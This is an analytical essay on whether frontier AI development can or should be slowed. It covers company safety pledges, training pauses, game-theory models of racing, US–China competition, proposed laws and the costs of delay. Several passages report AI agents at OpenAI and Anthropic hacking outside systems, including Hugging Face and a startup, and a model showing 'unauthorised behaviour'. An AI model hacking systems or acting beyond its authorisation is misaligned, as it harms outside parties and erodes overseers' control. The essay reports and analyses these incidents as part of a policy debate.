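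Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, in which the company promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had put sufficient safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic would hold back dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant ...", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites a report by Axios. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic's close reading, concludes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". It says the policy describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep AI safe but does not bind Anthropic to do it alone.

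OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival behaves recklessly, but not if the rival is careful. Anthropic's condition instead concerns its lead, which it can lose to a careful rival as well as a reckless one. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic's condition is also a weak basis for mutual restraint, because a rival cannot ensure Anthropic's caution by being cautious itself.

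Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully meeting that commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But that policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company originally promised.

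The clauses show that both companies expect competition to affect how careful they can be. They also make the companies less predictable, because a rival, regulator or employee who relies on the pledge now has to guess how the company will judge its position in the race. However, a company that weakens a promise is not necessarily acting less safely. There is also a reasonable argument against unconditional pledges, since a company that slows down alone loses ground and, in Gan's model, removes only a small part of the risk.

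Companies react when they fall behind. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed GPT-5 on key benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant to do so. None of the shelved projects was safety work, so the episode shows OpenAI hurrying but doesn't show it cutting safety. In the same week, Google released a version of Gemini 3 that it had delayed for safety evaluations.

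*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. The report would be more worrying if accurate, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team remains.

### How companies held back

Anthropic has twice delayed a model despite strong commercial pressure. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first version of Claude but held it back for more safety tests, partly because Amodei did not want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

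The second delay was shorter. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own releases. He ordered more tests. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

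In 2026 companies began to interrupt training as well as releases:

| Action | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What continued | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models near release (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Work that met stricter security rules | Yes, the largest run restarted on 28 August |
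| Anthropic pauses some training of unreleased models (summer) | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Other training | Apparently, by early September |
| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | More incidents involving its agents | No fixed term | Existing products | At least partly, since OpenAI has released a newer model |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Safety concerns among its researchers | No fixed term | Work on other models | OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
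| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model (announced 30 November) | No particular incident | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and existing products | No, it runs until January 2027 or later |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research projects involving Astra or hacking stayed on hold after OpenAI's two-week pause in August, until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until they met the new requirements, however long it took.

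The largest run resumed within two weeks of that announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI began releasing it that month with stronger safeguards. The pause allowed time for specific security work but did not delay the release for long.

Anthropic's summer pause became public only at the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to disclose a pause. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, but both companies were dealing with similar incidents at the same time, so the sequence is weak evidence of copying.

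OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of restraint, because the company had already paid to develop the model. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Most of these decisions followed an embarrassing failure. That fits the commercial account of safety, in which companies work hardest to prevent the accidents that customers and officials can see. Anthropic's November delay is the exception. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

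During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. These changes could matter more than the six-week delay, because they use staff and computing power that would otherwise go into capabilities. OpenAI's new monitoring also has an ongoing computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

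Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale work will recover some of the time lost to the delay, though far from all of it. The original start date also comes from Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. A company that finds 18,000 security issues may need a few extra weeks whatever its rivals are doing.

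Still, the simplest race models predict that neither of two evenly matched companies will slow down on its own, but these companies did. They gave up weeks in an industry where leads last months. This could mean that the companies care more about safety than the models assume, or that restraint has commercial benefits the models leave out.

### Who benefits from slowing down?

The commercial cost of a training pause comes later, when the next model arrives late and customers may have moved to a rival. That cost could be enormous for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. In December 2025 its annualized revenue was heading for $10 billion, and by August 2026 it was heading for $65 billion, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

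Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because it is a single day's price and the shares had already risen about 24% from their 25 November low before trading began that day.

Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists several readings of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, including that it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. The marketing theory has some logic, since calling for everyone to slow down is good publicity and requires nothing until somebody acts on it. It explains the November delay less well, because Anthropic had already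 sold its shares by then. A cynic could answer that the company was willing to delay only once it had raised the money.

Another charge is that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead. China's Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A rule that froze every company at its current level would help the leaders, but a limit on how far the most capable models can advance would help their rivals, because companies below the limit could keep going until they caught up. That may be one reason why Musk and Hassabis, whose companies trail the two leaders in Alberto's view, supported the proposal. A company that delays its own training also gives up part of its lead, so a wish to protect that lead cannot explain what Anthropic did in November.

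In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha attributes Amodei's warnings to a sense of duty and rejects the idea that they are meant to protect his market position. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm his motives. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's statements, and Anthropic's record is mixed. The Next Web reports that in early 2026 the company withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model.

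Recruitment may be the best commercial argument for restraint. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. At least once, a competitor has quickly matched a promise of this kind. After Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

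Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this mechanism appealing but sees two weaknesses. Candidates may praise a safety practice to help them get the job, which misleads other companies about how much recruits care about it. More seriously, Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have this influence, which encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

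If careful behaviour attracts staff and reassures investors, the pressure to race is weaker than the models suggest, whatever the motives of the people in charge. But this restraint lasts only as long as it benefits the company. There would be much stronger evidence that restraint can survive competition if a company continued its pause after a rival had used it to get ahead. Anthropic may face that choice in January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay then if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety.

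## Can AI development be slowed by restraint, agreement or law?

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If rivals continue whenever one company pauses, slowing AI might be impossible as well as expensive.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people can delay AI but not prevent it. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. This would mean that if one researcher refuses to build something, someone else will build it. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886,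 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

They accept that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes. A country can do without nuclear power because it can burn coal or gas. But they expect restrictions to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, as they think AI will.

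In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that no evidence could refute this theory. If people build a technology early, its advantage can't have been decisive, and if they never build it, it can't have mattered much. He also points out that people's choices sped up AI development. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. If choices can speed up a technology by years, other choices can presumably slow it down.

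The concession about delay matters more than the rest of the argument, because pacing AI development means delaying it. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, it could arrive before or after its developers know how to control it.

### Where restraint has held and where it has failed

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This example doesn't make a good case for caution, but it shows that a rule can hold back a technology even when the potential benefit is large.

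In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms stopped some of their own experiments. They drew up guidelines at the Asilomar Conference and resumed most of the work, with certain experiments still prohibited. The pause required scientists to wait, which is easier to accept than giving up a field. The group was also small, and most of its members were academics without investors expecting a product.

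Many countries have also held back from cloning people or editing the genes of babies, and Grace notes that they did so without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes anyway, the authorities imprisoned him. Widespread disapproval and the lack of a quick reward made this restraint possible. Barnett and colleagues observe that a country would wait decades for any competitive advantage from cloning. An AI company, by contrast, can start earning money from a better model on the day of its release.

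The US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the authorities a back door. Barnett and colleagues report that the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Anyone with an ordinary computer could copy and run it.

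A thief can copy the files of a finished AI model, just as with encryption software. But training a new frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, and governments can find the data centres and restrict the supply of chips. That makes training easier to control than encryption was, although the commercial incentive to develop AI is much greater than it was for cloning.

### When rivals can slow down together

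Grace doubts that AI is an arms race. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If either player builds, both lose 10 units with probability *p*. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other.

If the rival abstains, building yields −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 from abstaining when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and abstaining yields −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. Each player should therefore build whatever the other does when *p* is below 45%, abstain whatever the other does when *p* is above 90%, and build only if the other builds when *p* is in between.

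Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more realistic game, where two companies can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. It works as follows:

1. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The more capable company sets the frontier.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It stands for the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle.
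3. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits for good.
4. Until then, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing together therefore beats pacing together, and mutual pacing cannot last.

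Suppose one company is ahead and its rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way. If the leader slows down to stay at the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. Slowing down without its rival is worthwhile for the leader only when λ is above (1 − *g*)α. When λ is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

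To put invented numbers on this, let *g* be 0.5, α 40% a year and β 30% a year. The cutoffs are then 5% and 20% a year. The table shows what the leader's future profits are worth, in multiples of its current annual profit, if its rival needs a year to catch up and the discount rate is 15%:

| Hazard above the threshold | Leader races at once | Leader slows for a year, then both race | Leader slows for a year, then both pace |
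|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 3.5 | 8.7 |

If the risk is 3%, the leader does best by racing, and no promise from the rival would change that. At 25%, it should slow down even if the rival won't. At 10%, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Two companies with the same technology and the same risk could therefore end up either racing or slowing down, though both would prefer to slow down.

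One lab's restraint achieved little in Gan's model, but in this one it can start a lasting slowdown if the hazard is high enough and the rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, a common rule can also work more easily than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because each company mainly needs assurance that the other will comply. When the hazard is low, the rule would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from racing.

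Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 8%. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

Nobody knows which range the industry is in. The 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months in Gan's scenario would be far above the upper cutoff in this example. The 5% to 10% that AI researchers typically give in surveys, spread over many years, could be below the lower cutoff. The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real companies disagree about it. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, so delaying an agreement could make it harder to reach.

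Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see only each other's released models, so one that breaks the agreement gets a head start before its rival notices. With a hazard of 6% a year in the example above, pacing can be sustained only if companies release models less than about eight months after building them. With a hazard of 10%, the delay can be as long as three years and four months, and above 20%, pacing can be sustained whatever the delay. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile.

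This version assumes that a model poses no risk before its release. That is doubtful, since OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Would China overtake a slower America?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Many American politicians assume that this competition rules out slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, who wants the military to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because he thinks moving too slowly is riskier.

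Amodei makes a more detailed national-security case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind, he writes, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead, and to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another while denying them to their adversaries.

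The present gap is much smaller than three years. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind. If US companies moved at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the United States would lose six months of its lead, or nearly all of it.

But ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could keep up their current pace, because much of it comes from following the Americans. It compares them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help.

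The 6-to-7-month figure relies mainly on Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of American and Chinese models and finds an average gap of about seven months. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that Chinese companies recover 6.5 months through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measured.

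A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months of lead. If that relationship held, a limit that halved US companies' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months.

These estimates have several weaknesses:

- Release dates are a poor guide to what companies have built. US companies often keep their best models internal for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead for this reason.
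- The evidence on distillation is scarce. IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model.
- An average can hide the most important capability. Chinese companies seem to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That is also the skill that matters most for AI that builds AI.
- The past may not be a good guide. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If they keep working, China may fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on what American companies do, so an American slowdown would do less to slow it. (Chinese developers can still buy access through resellers, and many of a coding agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.)

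Delaying the release of models might set the United States back less. If American companies waited six more months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from during that time, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Musk favours something similar, saying that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

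If companies withheld their models, though, capabilities would keep growing internally and rivals would know less about one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this lack of information makes mutual pacing harder to sustain. So although withholding models best protects the lead over China, it could weaken an agreement between American companies unless somebody else can report on what they have built internally.

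Arbel and Tokson question whether there is an AI race to win, since the competition has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. Any lead tends to be temporary because rivals learn how it was achieved. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead helps rivals catch up. They argue that a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory only by using it to cripple the other country.

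Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few technologies spread slowly to rivals. Western companies have kept their lead in the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades because it depends on factories and practical know-how. AI that improved itself fast enough could also turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. But they wrote in May, six months before METR published its evidence that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Their argument is also stronger against the idea of permanent dominance than against Amodei's fear of a temporary but dangerous imbalance.

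Judging by ChinaTalk's figures, the United States could probably risk slowing down by a few months on its own, especially if it tightened its chip controls. A complete halt for a year or more would be much riskier. But Chinese companies that caught up would no longer have anyone to follow, and Zvi is less worried than Amodei that China would then advance the frontier much further.

### What the current proposals would bind

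The agreements the US government reached in September do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary, and the accord has no legal force. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks.

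| Measure | Status | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement (July) | Employees' request to the US government | Nothing yet, but it seeks tools for slowing automated AI development | Nobody |
| White House Accord (September) | Signed by six companies | No limit on speed | The companies and their auditors, without legal force |
| US–China talks (September) | Agreed by both governments | No limit on speed | Nobody |
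| Anthropic's waiting rule | In force at one company | Use of a new frontier model for AI research in its first 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's testing law (June) | Proposal | Release of models that pose unacceptable risks | The US government |
| Amodei's waiting period (November) | Proposal | Use of a new frontier model to help build the next one, for 60 to 90 days | The US government, through an agency that could extend the wait |
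| OpenAI's evolving limits | Proposal | How far AI may exceed human intelligence | A body able to measure this, which does not yet exist |

Amodei's June proposal resembles US aircraft regulation. Companies would have to let a qualified third party test any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. But a company could still train a more powerful model and use it internally, so the proposal would slow frontier development only indirectly.

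The waiting period he proposed in November applies inside the company. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it is meant to stop a chain reaction in which each AI model quickly builds a better one. If a model could build its successor in 30 days, there would be about twelve generations a year without a wait, about eight with Anthropic's 14-day rule, and three with a 90-day wait. The effect would be much smaller today, while a new generation takes many months, so the rule is mostly a precaution in case development speeds up. Older models could also continue the research during the wait.

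Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also says a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it complied with the law. Zvi supports both positions.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed evolving limits that would restrict AI capability directly, which is appealing because capability is what makes an AI dangerous. But today's models are far better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and worse than an ordinary employee at some office work. A limit on intelligence would require agreement on how to combine such uneven abilities, and companies would have good reasons to argue about the method.

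### Cartels and incumbents

Congress could take years to pass any of these proposals. In September Amodei urged companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and lawyers are already advising on this risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A law might therefore help even companies that already want to slow down, because it could allow them to do so together.

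Critics worry that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker that frontier companies can afford many lawyers and would use regulation to keep others out. He also faults Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

The first complaint, that these rules would protect incumbents, is only partly convincing. A small company that doesn't train frontier models would be exempt from the testing law, and a waiting period would hold back the company with the newest model while its rivals caught up. The burden would be greatest for a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would face the same rules as Anthropic with much less money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fewer competitors can make a race safer,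 so some protection for incumbents might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would also concentrate enormous power in a few companies.

The complaint about officials is harder to dismiss. In June Amodei proposed limiting the government's power to the four dangers and adding protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections would matter a great deal, because a government able to block any frontier model could use that power to punish a company it disliked.

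### Can anyone check?

A common rule does little if companies can break it secretly. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could check how a company trains its models as well as test the finished product. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators could shorten the time before rivals learn that a company has broken an agreement, even if that company hasn't released anything.

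Zvi reports that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own separate policy.

Checking China's compliance would be harder. Better training methods are easier to hide than large data centres, and neither the US nor China is likely to welcome the other's evaluators into its leading companies. Amodei calls for global coordination only "to the extent this is possible".

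Still, Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that governments need less verification when the danger is greater. If two governments were both convinced that the hazard was above the upper cutoff, each would have reason to slow down even without seeing what the other was building. Grace similarly argues that good information could achieve much of what a treaty would, since nobody needs a treaty to avoid something they believe will kill them. The US–China channel for AI incidents could help both governments learn how dangerous the technology is, though it does not limit how fast either country develops it.

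## What would be lost by waiting, and how much risk is worth taking to avoid it?

Even if governments could slow AI development, people might die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure the diseases that kill most of them.

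### What faster AI could bring

Amodei (2024), the chief executive who now wants developers to slow down, makes a detailed case for the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. It could help cure most diseases, lengthen lives, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

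Amodei starts with biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei therefore thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

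Turning a discovery into a treatment still takes time, though. Amodei accepts that cells grow at a fixed speed, good data are often missing, and human trials can take years. Suppose finding a new drug takes five years and testing it takes eight. Finding it ten times as fast would cut the total from 13 years to 8.5. AI might also improve the trials, but some of the waiting would remain.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes more sweeping claims. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that productivity growth would "accelerate dramatically" and bring new industries, new jobs and higher wages (Fortune, 2023). He also considers developing AI a moral obligation, according to NAB Amplify. In a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argues that the free market should decide AI's future.

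Advanced AI might also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, a delay would leave everyone exposed to such dangers for longer, including the misuse of existing AI.

Some of the predicted speed-up has arrived. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Claude models have since contributed to cryptography and quantum computing. A computer can check much of that work quickly, but it can't check as quickly whether a drug prolongs life. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but in Hong's tests this year, no model met the standard for an employee, let alone a Nobel Prize winner.

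A slowdown at the frontier would also postpone only part of the gain, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models, as Rodriguez points out. How much is postponed depends on what limits medical progress. If existing models can already suggest more drugs than laboratories can test, a better model next year would only add to the drugs waiting to be tested, and faster trials would save more lives than faster AI. If no existing model can find the right idea, a year's delay in AI could postpone a cure by a full year.

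### How much safety a year must buy

To give the case for speed its best chance, suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would cost about 62 million lives, or 0.75% of a world population of about 8.3 billion. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who died waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

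Less favourable assumptions about AI, or more weight on the future, make the break-even point much lower:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.075 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and each person saved lives 10 more years | 62 million years of life | 0.02 points |
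| AI ends all deaths, and 10 future people count for each person now alive | 62 million lives | 0.07 points |

The third row counts years of life because people who survive one disease usually die of something else later, while in a catastrophe everyone alive would lose an average of about 40 more years. The last row includes future people, who would lose their whole lives to extinction but almost nothing to a short delay, since AI would still arrive before they were born. With 1,000 future people for each person alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 130,000 would be enough to justify the delay.

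These figures assume a delay to the whole field. If Anthropic's six-week delay held everyone up by six weeks, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.09 points in the first case.

The same arithmetic limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If someone puts the risk at 10%, a delay can reduce it by at most 10 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, the deaths during a delay of about 13 years would cancel that benefit if AI could have prevented all of them. If AI could have prevented only a tenth of them, the limit would be more than a century.

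Counting future generations doesn't always favour waiting, because humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. If advanced AI would remove those other dangers, humanity should wait only while each year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance of some other extinction that year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily such a calculation could justify accepting a risk of a few percent.

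### Extinction risk and economic growth

AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from extra money once they are already rich. Jones writes the wellbeing, or utility, of a person who consumes *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

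or *ū* + log *c* when γ is 1. Being dead has a utility of 0, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than that. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, however rich a person becomes.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption. Society should stop using AI when that value reaches 10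 times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

With γ at 1, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life relative to consumption is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is 1 today. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the first year's loss would be 12% and its gain 10%, so society should not start at all, whichever value of γ is right.

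Jones's second model has a single risk, which society takes at the moment it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| γ | AI does not lengthen lives | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the first figure only to 7.1%, because a very rich person gains little from consuming more. Longer life doesn't lose its value like this. Jones starts with a death rate of 1% a year and a net discount rate of 1%, so a lifetime at constant utility is worth 1/(1% + 1%) = 50 years of that utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(1% + 0.5%) = 67 years. Someone with nothing left to gain from money would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange, since three-quarters of 67 is 50.

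Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and a net discount rate of −0.45%, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises from 30% to 91% if it does. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, which would deny longer lives to every future generation. A delay would deny them only to people who died before it ended, so the rise doesn't contradict the break-even calculation, in which future generations made caution more valuable.

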